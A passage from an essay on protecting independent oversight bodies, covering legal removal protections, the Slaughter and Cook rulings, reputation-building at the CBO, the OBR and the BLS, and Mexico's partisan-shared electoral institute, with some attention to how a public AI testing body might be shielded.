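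A law that allows the heads of an oversight body to be removed only for cause protects them from dismissal at will, and other protections depend on it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor points out in the *Slaughter* dissent that a president who can fire at will can end a 14-year term at any moment, and can defeat a rule reserving seats for the other party by firing everyone in them. The courts must also act quickly for the law to work. Humphrey died before the court ruled in his favor, and his heirs received only back pay. If judges can keep an official in office while the case continues, a government gains much less from an unlawful dismissal.

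Funding an oversight body outside the yearly budget protects it from cuts and the threat of cuts. The Federal Reserve, for example, sets its own budget without congressional control. A multi-year grant offers weaker protection, but most legislatures would accept it more easily. A levy on the companies the body supervises also frees it from the yearly budget, but makes it depend on that industry for money.

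A legal duty to publish makes it harder to suppress a report. The law can set a publication date and name the official who signs off the report, so that a minister cannot just delay it. No such law covered the American AI centre when its reports stopped in 2026. A duty to publish AI test results does need exceptions, for instance for details that would help someone build a weapon, but a government could stretch them to cover findings that are merely embarrassing.

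A narrow mandate gives opponents less to attack. In *Slaughter*, Gorsuch complained of independent agencies that had used broad powers to require climate disclosures and to ban most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. A body with one clear task is less open to this charge, and outsiders can more easily see when a minister pushes it into other work. But a narrow mandate goes out of date quickly. If the law allowed an AI institute to test only for cyber and biological risks, it would need a new law to study an unforeseen danger.

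Entrenching an oversight body in a constitution or treaty guards against its abolition and the repeal of all its other protections. The independence of the European Central Bank rests on the EU treaties, which member states can amend only unanimously. A national constitution offers less security when one party can change it alone, as Fidesz could in Hungary. Britain has no entrenched laws, so any government with a reliable majority in Parliament can repeal laws passed by its predecessors.

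An expiry date weakens a body's legal protection because opponents can end the body by blocking renewal, without repealing the law. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States lapse in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832. When a law has no expiry date, opponents need a majority to repeal it.

None of these tools stops a campaign to discredit the body, and a court can strike down any of them.

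### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2025 Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse either of them of any of these faults, but told them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, so she remained out of office.

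On 29 June 2026 the justices decided six to three that the limit on removing FTC commissioners violates the Constitution. Roberts wrote the opinion. Justices Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined it in full, and Justice Thomas joined all but one part. Roberts began with the Constitution's text, which gives the executive power to a single president. He reasoned that officials who exercise that power are the president's assistants, so the president must be able to dismiss them, and voters can then hold the president responsible for what they do. He also argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789 and that the court had confirmed it in 1926.

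In *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, the court had upheld the FTC's protection because it found that the commission exercised no executive power. Roberts replied that the FTC now enforces some 80 statutes. It makes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them in federal court. An agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

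Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, objected that Congress had designed agencies around that decision for more than 90 years. Dozens of agencies have similar provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and the president can now probably dismiss their members at will. Trump had already dismissed dozens of such officials, and members of at least eight agencies had gone to court.

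The ruling also weakens the case for legal protection in a way that Gorsuch described, though he voted with the majority. After 1935, Congress gave independent agencies very broad powers, quite possibly because no president could control them. The president now controls these agencies, which still have those powers. When the court finds a removal rule unconstitutional, it generally strikes down the rule and leaves the rest of the law in force. Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

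A legislature that creates a powerful body and relies on the law to keep it neutral may therefore end up giving the power to the person it meant to exclude. The legislature could guard against this by making the body's powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection, but such a ruling would then leave the industry without a regulator.

### *Trump v. Cook* and the exception for the central bank

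The court published its ruling on Cook the same day. Biden had appointed Cook to the Federal Reserve's board for a term ending in 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing Cook of claiming two homes as a principal residence in 2021 to get better mortgage terms. Within half an hour Trump posted that Cook must resign. On 25 August Trump announced Cook's dismissal, the first time a president had moved to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. A district court ordered that Cook stay in office while the case continued, and the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order.

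The justices refused by five votes to four. Roberts again wrote the opinion, joined by Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson. The administration had argued that courts could not review a president's reasons for removing a governor, and that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough to justify removal. Roberts held that courts can review the reasons and that the cause must be substantial. How substantial a cause is depends partly on the seriousness of the misconduct and its connection with the job. A lower standard would let a president use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would have this in mind when they voted.

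Roberts decided the case on the narrower ground that a governor with a fixed term has a right to know the charges and answer them before dismissal. A social media post did not meet that requirement. The court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and it left Trump free to try again with proper notice. In August 2026 a White House aide wrote to Cook that Trump was considering removing her and gave her until 26 August to respond, according to Fortune (2026).

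The majority also held that the Federal Reserve's protection is constitutional, although the administration had not challenged it. Roberts relied mainly on history, reasoning that the founders kept the First Bank out of the president's control, their successors did the same with the Second, and the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. He also noted that private banks own its regional branches and that appearing independent matters as much as being independent. He had already treated the Federal Reserve as a possible special case in *Slaughter*.

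The justices also considered the economic consequences. Kavanaugh wrote that even brief uncertainty about the Federal Reserve could cause turmoil in the world economy. The court usually releases opinions one after another, but the Washington Examiner's *Roberts threads the needle on executive power* (2026) suggests that it posted these two together so that investors would not spend half an hour believing the president had gained control of the bank.

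Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and found the two rulings in "serious tension". *Slaughter* sets a rule for every agency that enforces the law against private parties, while *Cook* exempts one of them, the Federal Reserve. Barrett asked how history could support both. She also asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers have enough to do with monetary policy, and whether history might justify other exceptions. She objected mainly that the court had settled such a large question in a few paragraphs when neither side had argued it.

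The charge of inconsistency has force, because the Federal Reserve has enforcement powers over private parties, which would count as executive power under the test in *Slaughter*. Roberts answered only part of Barrett's objection, in a footnote. He accepted the Fed's existing powers but did not promise that Congress could add powers that have little to do with monetary policy. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh signed both majority opinions, but of the other justices, only Thomas argued that the Fed's protection is unconstitutional. The exception therefore looks more likely to last than the reasoning behind it.

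### What the rulings leave open for a federal AI body

An AI regulator that could impose rules, fine developers or stop a release would exercise executive power by the court's definition. A president could therefore dismiss its heads at will, even if the statute said otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the court may look for a founding-era precedent when judging any further exceptions, and AI regulation has no obvious one. Congress also could not safely put the regulator inside the Federal Reserve, given Roberts's footnote.

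Congress would still have some indirect tools. The Senate could refuse to confirm an unsuitable head. The law could require the regulator to follow set procedures, have a minimum number of members present, or win the vote of at least one minority-party member. The court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, so a duty to publish would probably survive.

A rule about votes or attendance can also backfire, because a president could fire the minority's members and leave the regulator unable to act. Developers would then be blocked from releasing models if the law requires the regulator's permission, but free to release them if the law allows any release the regulator doesn't object to.

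A body that only tests and advises has a better chance of lawful protection. In the part of *Slaughter* that Thomas did not join, the other five justices in the majority noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. They cited an earlier decision for the point that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress to legislate. An institute that tested models with the developers' consent and published the results would come close to that description. It would fit less well if it could also compel developers to hand over models, because Roberts counted investigating businesses for compliance among the FTC's executive tasks.

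The current American centre sits inside the Commerce Department, so a court might well treat its director as part of the president's administration even though the centre only tests and advises. A director appointed by the commerce secretary might count as an "inferior officer", one who works under a more senior official. Past decisions let Congress limit the removal of some inferior officers with narrow duties. *Slaughter* did not overrule those decisions, but the Congressional Research Service thinks it may have cast doubt on them. The Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language is broad enough to give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees.

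Congress could instead give a federal charter to a private testing organisation. Roberts mentioned the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as chartered bodies that nobody thinks hold executive power. The president could not dismiss a chartered tester's leaders, but the tester would have no power over developers and no automatic access to government secrets.

A body under Congress has the clearest support in the opinion. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions, provided it does not force them on the president. An AI office of this kind could test models, question developers and report to committees, much as the Congressional Budget Office reports on the budget. It could not fine a company or block a release, because the court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. It would depend on majorities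 in Congress for its money and its head, so a hostile Congress would threaten it more than a hostile president would.

Even its safety from the president is uncertain. Trump also tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. A lower court let her stay in office while she challenged the dismissal. The administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, and the Court deferred the request until it had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*, as Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)* records. It then refused the request, but said this was not a ruling on whether the president had the power to dismiss her.

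## The case for a reputation earned through work

A court can strike down a removal rule, as the Supreme Court did in *Slaughter*, and a majority can repeal one. On another view, an oversight body lasts when many different groups believe it does useful work that nobody else can do, because a politician who attacks it then has to face all of them. In the inflation example, a government stood to gain 6.25 points by firing its central banker. A reputation can deter the firing much as a law does, by making the government's losses from it greater than that gain.

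### How a reputation becomes protection

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter drew the theory from American history. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he asked why the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won so much freedom from politicians in the decades around 1900, while the Interior Department did not. He calls an agency autonomous when it can keep acting on its own wishes without politicians, interest groups or courts stopping or reversing it. They may have the legal power to do so but think they would lose too much by using it.

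The Post Office started out knowing more than any rival about how to run a national delivery network. In the 1890s its officials used that knowledge to try out free delivery to farms, and country people saw the results and soon wanted more. Postal inspectors also pursued lotteries and obscene material, which pleased moral reformers who had little else in common with farmers or mail-order firms. When postal officials then wanted to run a savings bank, private bankers objected, but Congress approved it in 1910.

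The allies' opposed interests matter because a governing party can ignore complaints from people who always vote against it, but has more trouble doing so when its own supporters complain too. Carpenter's later book *Reputation and Power* (2010) describes a similar case at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and in 1962 Congress gave the agency more power. Drug companies disliked the FDA's delays, but its approval helped them sell their products, so they too stood to lose if people stopped trusting the agency.

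The theory can become circular if researchers infer an agency's good reputation from its survival. Carpenter's comparison with the Interior Department helps, but a fair test needs evidence of the agency's reputation that dates from before the attack. A government can also undo a reputation without attacking it. An essay in American Affairs argues that federal agencies lost their networks of outside experts when reformers merged specialised bureaus, such as the Bureau of Entomology, into general departments.

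### Four kinds of reputation

Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define a reputation as a set of beliefs about an organisation's capacities, intentions, history and mission, spread across several audiences. Carpenter separates four kinds:

- Technical: the staff have the skill and knowledge the job needs.
- Procedural: the body follows the law and its own rules.
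- Moral: it is honest and protects the people it is supposed to serve.
- Performance: it gets the job done.

Different parts of an agency's reputation can conflict. During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, the FDA's careful drug trials supported its reputation for technical competence, but dying patients thought the agency was failing them.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the government's official economic forecasts, has to follow a rule that can make those forecasts less accurate. Parliament requires it to base them on the government's stated policy. Governments repeatedly say that fuel duty will rise with inflation and then don't raise it, so the OBR has to include revenue in its central forecast that it has good reason to doubt.

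Honesty can also conflict with procedure. The OBR privately shares early drafts of its forecast with the Treasury. In November 2025, after weeks of press speculation about a shortfall in the public finances, the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, sent a parliamentary committee the dates and totals of those drafts. They showed that the government had been on course to meet its budget rules before the chancellor, the finance minister, gave a gloomy speech about the outlook. The disclosure corrected the public record but gave ministers a reason to be less open with the OBR.

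### The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has estimated the cost of bills for the US Congress since 1975. It has very little legal protection, and either chamber can remove its director by a simple vote. Neither has done so, although both parties have had cause to be angry.

In 1994 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), under a director chosen by Democrats, found that President Bill Clinton's health plan would widen the deficit in its first years, though the White House had promised savings. In 2009 CBO director Douglas Elmendorf, also chosen by a Democratic Congress, told senators that the party's health bills would not slow the growth of federal health spending. The Democratic leader in the Senate responded by suggesting that he run for Congress. In 2017 the CBO estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured, and some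 Republicans proposed abolishing its budget analysis division and the division's 89 posts. The House rejected the proposal by 309 votes to 116, and about half the Republicans voted against it.

The Republicans' complaint in 2017 had some substance. The CBO had predicted about twice as many people would buy insurance through the 2010 health law's marketplaces as actually did. The office regularly publishes comparisons of its forecasts with what happened. Critics could easily find such errors there, but others could also see that the office missed in both directions and did no worse than private forecasters.

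In 2025 the CBO estimated that President Trump's tax and spending law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The White House called the office partisan, although its director had served in George W. Bush's Treasury. Senate Republicans had the CBO recalculate the figure using a baseline that treated extending earlier tax cuts as costing nothing. The CBO's reputation protected the office and made its arithmetic useful even to its critics, but Congress passed the law despite the estimate.

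Elmendorf told British members of parliament in May 2026 that, as director of the CBO, he never discussed its estimates with the head of the president's budget office (Treasury Committee, *The OBR*, 2026). Only technical staff talked to their counterparts in government, which left fewer openings for political pressure. He also said that the CBO's latest forecast discussed how higher tariffs and lower immigration, both central policies of the president, hold back productivity. The office was therefore still publishing unwelcome findings in 2026. Demand for trusted budget estimates is unlikely to fall soon, since the federal deficit reached $2 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year (Halaschak, *Federal deficit rose to $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*, 2026).

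### The Office for Budget Responsibility

The OBR has stronger legal protection than the CBO. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a 2011 law gives the OBR a right to government information and requires the committee's consent before a chancellor can appoint or dismiss any of the OBR's three leading members. These protections did not stop Liz Truss's government from announcing some £45 billion of tax cuts in September 2022 without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Government borrowing costs jumped, the Bank of England had to buy bonds to steady the market, and within a month the chancellor had lost his job and Truss had announced her resignation.

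Supporters of the OBR often treat this as proof of its value. Investors would probably have disliked the tax cuts anyway, and the borrowing strategies of pension funds made the fall in bond prices worse, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from the missing forecast. But politicians of all parties concluded that leaving out the OBR was dangerous. The reputation it had already earned helped produce a law, passed under the new Labour government in 2024. A chancellor who plans tax or spending measures worth at least 1% of national output must now ask the OBR for a forecast first, and if the chancellor doesn't, the OBR can publish one anyway.

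Another crisis, in November 2025, was the OBR's own fault. On budget day, outsiders opened its forecast online before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had presented the budget to Parliament. Hughes resigned on 1 December. In February 2026 he told the Treasury Committee that the early release had been a "technical but serious error" for which he took full responsibility. The OBR had commissioned two investigations, one led by its non-executive directors and one by the National Cyber Security Centre, and published both in full. One investigation recommended a deeper check of earlier releases, which a minister promised in the Commons (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate*, 2025). The OBR had to publish its March 2026 forecast through the Treasury because its new system was not ready.

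The government was slow to fill the vacancy. At a Treasury Committee hearing in June, an MP pointed out that recruitment had begun only on 20 February, almost three months after Hughes left. Reeves nominated the economist Jonathan Haskel in June, according to Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* (2026), and the committee approved him in July. Two remaining members ran the office in the meantime. There is no evidence that ministers delayed on purpose, but a body without a chair is poorly placed to answer heavy criticism.

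The criticism concerned more than the leak. Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that British budget policy has worsened since 2010. The government's rules depend on a forecast several years ahead. The gap between that forecast and the target, known as headroom, swings unpredictably every six months. Ministers respond by cutting and restoring investment, which is easier to change than running costs but suffers most from stops and starts.

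Davies describes a real problem, but the OBR did not choose the rules. Sir Robert Chote, its first chair, told MPs that a chancellor may reject the forecast and explain why, or change the policy or the rule. The years since 2010 also included a pandemic and an energy crisis, so the OBR did not necessarily cause the poor results. In favour of such watchdogs, *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites evidence that they lower a government's borrowing costs. But careful governments may be more willing to create a watchdog, which could also explain the lower costs.

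In September 2026 the Treasury Committee, which has members from three parties, rejected any fundamental change to the OBR. Its report, *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), warns politicians against blaming the forecaster for hard choices. A month later the OBR gave John Healey, Andy Burnham's new chancellor, bad news for his first budget. Conflict in the Middle East had cut his headroom by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion (Investment Week, *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock*, 2026).

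### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the country's monthly figures on jobs and prices. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak hiring in July and reduced its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump called the numbers rigged and fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

Such revisions are routine, because the first estimate rests on the employers who have answered the survey by then and changes as more answers arrive. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) explains that a commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release, so McEntarfer could hardly have rigged them. She was in the second year of a four-year term, but the law let the president end it early.

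The BLS had defenders in both parties. William Beach, the commissioner in Trump's first term, called the complaints "totally groundless", according to The Washington Times (2025). The libertarian magazine Reason also defended the data in *You Can Still Trust the BLS—for Now* (2025). None of this got McEntarfer her job back. Many of the organisations that protested were associations of statisticians and data users, which had expertise but few votes to offer.

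The defenders may have mattered more when Trump chose a successor. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the BLS, then withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. The post went to Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the BLS since 2015. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 on 7 August 2026. Hours earlier, the BLS had announced its largest downward revisions since those over which Trump fired McEntarfer. It had also reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation, and nobody has found evidence of manipulation.

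This is fairly good evidence that the agency's working culture outlasted the attack. It is weaker evidence that the agency's reputation protected it, since senators may have objected to Antoni for personal reasons.

Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the economic damage in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, using an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertain economic policy. The index averaged 251 in the week before the dismissal and 378 in the week after, but the job revisions and a Federal Reserve governor's resignation came on the same day as the dismissal. After allowing for the revisions, they attributed to the firing only the share of articles on uncertainty that mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS, a rise of 22 points, or 9%. From this they estimated about $20 billion in lost output, and benefits of about $25 for every dollar of the agency's budget.

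The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is little more than a guess, because it rests on two weeks of data and a count of search results. The ratio also compares the cost of one dismissal with a year's budget, so it does not mean that another dollar for the BLS would buy $25 of trust. Erica Groshen, one of the four researchers, is a former BLS commissioner.

In surveys by SSRS (2026) that gave examples such as the unemployment rate, the share of Americans who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 53% in June 2025 to 47% in March 2026, with little difference between Republicans and Democrats. AP-NORC (2026) asked about information from federal agencies generally, and found that since 2024 the share with at least moderate trust had risen from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fallen from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Who runs the government seems to affect people's trust in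 its statistics somewhat less than their trust in the government as a whole. Neither poll can separate the effect of the firing from the effects of other events in those months.

### Publication habits that help

All three bodies try to publish their methods before their results. If a forecaster explains in advance how it will count the effects of a tax cut, a minister can less easily claim that it invented the method to embarrass the government. At the BLS, Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the public would hear about it beforehand.

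The OBR found that openness about methods has a drawback. After it explained in 2022 how it would credit policies that help the economy grow, the Treasury sent it a great many proposals, most with tiny effects. The OBR then decided to count only policies that change national output by at least 0.1% within five years, which cut the number that qualified from 19 to six. Chote noticed that in ten years the Treasury had never brought him a paper about a policy that had disappointed.

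A fixed release calendar protects a body much as a legal duty to publish does. When everyone knows the date of the next jobs report, its absence would be news. But a calendar does not help if the work stops. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect the data for October's unemployment rate, so it did not publish a monthly rate for the first time in its history.

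Correcting errors openly is the habit opponents can most easily exploit. Trump presented the BLS's revisions as proof of fraud. Hiding revisions is worse, because the agency would then really be misleading people, and a single leak would expose it. The law requires the OBR to assess its own accuracy every year. Hughes told MPs that its forecasts had been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones over the first three years of the forecast, but less accurate in the fourth and fifth. In recent years, departmental spending above the government's plans explained all of the error in borrowing forecasts at that range. Critics can quote the bad result, but they can hardly say the OBR concealed it.

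The CBO and the OBR also decline to recommend policies. Elmendorf said that people who told him nobody had elected him were right, and that this was why the CBO offered only analysis. Abstaining is not essential, since by Chote's count 42 of the world's 55 fiscal watchdogs make recommendations. The Dutch forecasting bureau, the CPB, takes a middle course by publishing menus of possible policies. Its former head, Laura van Geest, told MPs that the trick is to include something for every party. When spending exceeds the government's ceiling, the CPB reports the number and the State Council judges whether the excess is acceptable.

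The case for these habits rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Nobody has compared a large group of similar bodies with and without them. Bodies that already feel secure may also find it easier to admit mistakes, so the habit could be a result of security rather than a cause.

### Slow to build and quick to lose

One objection is that a reputation takes decades to build and can be lost quickly. The CBO has had 50 years to build its own, while Hungary's Fiscal Council had barely two before Orbán's government dismantled it. UK AISI earned its standing with ministers in three years, but few groups outside government depend on it yet. AI testing is also too immature to offer the long record of checkable results that a forecaster builds up.

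The OBR's leak suggests that the second half of the objection is too strong. The leak happened in a single morning and the chair lost his job, but the office kept its powers and its cross-party support. The mistake was procedural and did not affect the forecast, and the OBR admitted it at once. Britain's Office for National Statistics fared worse after a slower failure in its main task. Its labour market survey became unreliable, and the chair of its supervisory board and its chief statistician both stepped down. In September 2026, about three years after the problems emerged, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) still described an organisation trying to recover.

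McEntarfer's dismissal is a harder case for the theory. A reputation belongs to an institution, and most people who value its numbers will accept a new head if the numbers remain trustworthy. A president who wants to punish one official may therefore face few consequences. That leaves the head exposed, and a successor who has seen this happen may become more cautious without being told to.

Van Geest thinks dismissal is the smaller danger, because everyone sees it. She told MPs that underfunding a body is "the way to kill an organisation", since it can then no longer do its work and so loses its reputation. Tight budgets under both parties have hurt the BLS. At the start of 2026 more than a third of its senior posts were vacant, and in 2025 it had shrunk the sample behind its consumer price index and dropped about 350 producer price indexes. If the quality of its figures declines, a future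 president may be right to call them unreliable.

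## The case for giving rival parties a share of control

An agency with accurate figures and open methods may still fail to persuade people who think the other party chose its staff. One response is to let each party choose some of the officials and watch the rest, instead of looking for officials everybody considers neutral. A defeated party then doesn't have to trust its opponents or the experts, because its own nominees were present and would have reported any cheating.

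This argument is more about politicians than voters, because party leaders decide whether to concede defeat and many of their supporters follow their lead. Estévez, Magar and Rosas (2008) argue in *Partisanship in non-partisan electoral agencies and democratic compliance* that a party will tolerate an occasional ruling against it if it knows that someone on the board is guarding its interests.

### The main designs

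The simplest design gives the main parties equal numbers of seats. On the US Federal Election Commission (FEC), no more than three of the six commissioners may belong to one party, and any important decision needs four votes.

If a legislature must approve an oversight body's members by a supermajority, such as two-thirds, the governing party usually needs votes from its rivals. Parties can also send non-voting observers, who can read the documents and object before a decision but cannot block it. Mexico's parties have non-voting seats on the council that runs elections and on its committees.

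A country can also take the choice away from the parties by having a neutral panel draw up a shortlist, from which the legislature picks a name or draws one by lot. The appointee owes the job to nobody, but the result still depends on who sat on the panel. If three of the five people on the list lean towards one party, a fair draw will pick one of them 60% of the time, and that party has little reason to negotiate.

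### How the votes add up

Suppose a board has three members from party A and three from party B, and needs four votes to act. When someone complains about a party A candidate, B's members vote to investigate, A's members vote against, and the complaint fails 3–3. A complaint about a party B candidate fails the same way. Neither party can use the board against the other, but candidates of both parties have little to fear from it. A seventh, neutral member would break the tie, but the parties would then fight over who chooses that member.

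A supermajority rule works differently. For example, a legislature of 100 seats might need 67 votes to fill a post. Candidates' political positions range from 0 on the left to 10 on the right. The Left party's ideal candidate is at 2 and the Right party's is at 8, and each party would rather leave the post empty than accept someone too far from its ideal.

| Left's seats | Right's seats | Distance each party accepts | Left accepts | Right accepts | Result |
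|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 4 points | 0 to 6 | 4 to 10 | A moderate between 4 and 6 |
| 55 | 45 | 2 points | 0 to 4 | 6 to 10 | The post stays empty |
| 70 | 30 | 2 points | 0 to 4 | 6 to 10 | Left appoints its ideal candidate alone |

The rule therefore produces moderates only when both sides dislike a vacancy enough to compromise. A government that is happy to leave the body idle can refuse every candidate. When there are several posts to fill, the parties can also avoid compromise by trading a candidate at 2 for a candidate at 8, which gives them a balanced board of partisans instead of moderates.

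### Mexico's parties choose the referees

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico for seven decades, and until 1996 the interior minister chaired the council that ran federal elections. A reform that year removed the minister and made the Federal Electoral Institute independent. Its new council had a president and eight other councillors, none of them party members. The lower house elected them by a two-thirds vote for seven-year terms.

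Under an informal bargain, each party proposed councillors roughly in proportion to its seats, none could name a majority, and each could veto the others' nominees. In 1996 the PRI sponsored three of the nine councillors, the conservative National Action Party (PAN) two, and the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) and a small ally four between them. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000, and accepted both results.

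Most observers credited the councillors' neutrality. Estévez and colleagues tested this by studying 1,699 council votes between October 1996 and July 2006, 57% of which were unanimous. They used the other 728 to place each councillor on a scale, with those who usually voted alike close together. If sponsorship made no difference, councillors with the same sponsor should have been scattered along the scale.

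Of 20 councillors, 18 had positions that fitted their sponsors. From left to right, the council of 1996 to 2000 had three councillors sponsored by the left, the PAN's two, the PRI's three and one erratic PRD nominee. The researchers calculated that a random order would begin with three of the left's councillors followed by the PAN's two only about three times in a thousand. This somewhat overstates the support for their theory, because they chose which order to test after seeing the results, and other groupings would also have seemed to fit. But a separate test of the rankings also found clear differences between the parties on every council. In a later paper with a more flexible method, Magar, Rosas and Estévez (2022) described the evidence as "generally, but not entirely" consistent with their view.

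The votes cannot show whether councillors followed instructions or whether the parties had picked people who already agreed with them. The researchers conclude that, either way, the councillors acted as watchdogs for their sponsors. Estévez, Magar and Rosas's *Preferencias en regulación electoral* (2012) argues that if the councillors' biases balance, the institute as a whole is impartial.

Councillors also had reasons to compromise. The parties could appeal against any decision to an electoral court, and were more likely to do so when the vote was divided. Newspaper reports showed that 13 of the 20 councillors had faced threats of impeachment, though Congress never tried one. Two or more councillors voted against the majority in fewer than 16% of votes.

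### The election of 2006

When the council members' terms ended in 2003, the PRD demanded the council's presidency and then broke off the talks. The PAN, the PRI and the Green Party filled all nine seats without it. Three years later the PRD's presidential candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, lost to the PAN's Felipe Calderón by about half a percentage point. López Obrador alleged fraud, and his supporters camped for weeks on Mexico City's main avenue. The electoral court ordered a recount at about 9% of polling stations and upheld the result. In surveys afterwards, half of PRD voters said Mexico was not a democracy, compared with 16% of PAN voters.

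Estévez and colleagues think the new council's trouble came from leaving out the PRD. Many commentators instead blamed increased partisanship, but the researchers found that the council's party blocs were looser than before. The PRI's three nominees on the first council had voted together in 90% of contested votes, while its four on the new one did so in only 35%. Four people have more chances to disagree than three, so the comparison exaggerates the change, but it doesn't support the claim that partisanship had increased.

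The closeness of the result is an equally plausible cause. The PRI had lost the presidency in 2000 by more than six points, which left much less to dispute. The election of 2012 is a better test, because by then the PRD had helped to choose the council. López Obrador lost again, by more than six points, and again rejected the result. But the PRD's leaders signed a pact with the winner within months, while López Obrador left to build a new party, Morena. Giving a party a share of control may reassure its leaders without reassuring its candidate.

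The PRD had regained its say through a reform in 2007 that ended some councillors' terms early. According to the US Embassy in Mexico's *IFE Reforms Take Hold* (2008), Congress was supposed to replace three of them by December but could not agree until February. It then appointed one nominee from each of the three big parties, the kind of trade described above. The reform was a concession to an aggrieved loser and may well have helped, but it also showed future councillors that the parties could remove them at any time by agreeing on a new law. Reforms had already cut short the terms of three of the four earlier groups of councillors.

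### López Obrador attacks the institute as president

In 2014 a further reform turned the body into the National Electoral Institute (INE), with 11 councillors serving nine-year terms. The existing parties shared the choice of councillors a few months before Morena gained legal recognition, so the party that would soon be the largest had no say.

The INE ran the 2018 election, which López Obrador won by about 30 points. As president, he kept attacking it as expensive and hostile to his movement. The complaint about cost had some basis, since Mexican elections are expensive and councillors had gone to court to keep their salaries higher than the president's. In 2022 he proposed that voters elect the councillors directly. This required a constitutional amendment, which failed in the lower house that December because Morena and its allies did not have two-thirds of the votes.

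López Obrador's response, known as Plan B, was a set of ordinary laws that needed only a simple majority. The INE estimated that they would abolish about 85% of the posts in its career electoral service, whose staff organise elections in the districts. They also weakened the institute's power to punish candidates. Large crowds protested in February 2023. The Supreme Court suspended the changes in March and struck them down in June by nine votes to two, because the governing majority in Congress had rushed the bills through without giving legislators time to read and debate them. The ruling concerned procedure, so it left open whether Congress could shrink the institute after a proper debate.

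Exclusion only partly explains this second attack. Morena had helped choose four new councillors in 2020, so by the time of Plan B it had the kind of share that, according to the theory, should have made it less hostile. López Obrador had also won the presidency under the institute's supervision. He may still have resented his earlier losses, however many seats his party was given, or he may have wanted a weaker election authority, as many governments do.

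The two-thirds rule protected the INE from the constitutional reform, and the Supreme Court protected it from Plan B. Both protections then weakened. In 2024 Morena and its allies won more than two-thirds of the lower house (last row of the table). They also passed a reform under which voters elect judges, and a newly elected Supreme Court took office in September 2025.

### From a lottery to an empty chair

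Control of the INE had already changed in 2023, when four councillors' terms ended. The parties could not agree on replacements, so the lower house drew names by lot from a panel's shortlists, and Guadalupe Taddei became president. A 2024 law gave Taddei what El Financiero's *¿Cómo llegó Guadalupe Taddei al INE?* (2026) calls superpowers, including the power to appoint senior officials without the other councillors' approval. Any allies the parties still had on the council could no longer block those appointments.

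Taddei resigned in October 2026 over alleged irregularities in contracts, including deals with suppliers connected to people around the president's office at the institute. The federal audit office had announced an investigation. Morena senator Gerardo Fernández Noroña called the affair a smear campaign by the right and said nobody had shown that Taddei profited (Cuarto Poder, *INE confirma renuncia de Taddei*, 2026). The other councillors chose a fellow councillor, Blanca Yassahara Cruz García, as interim president, and the institute asked Congress to restore collective decisions (Ponce, Zepeda and Dávila, *INE sesiona para formalizar a presidenta interina*, 2026).

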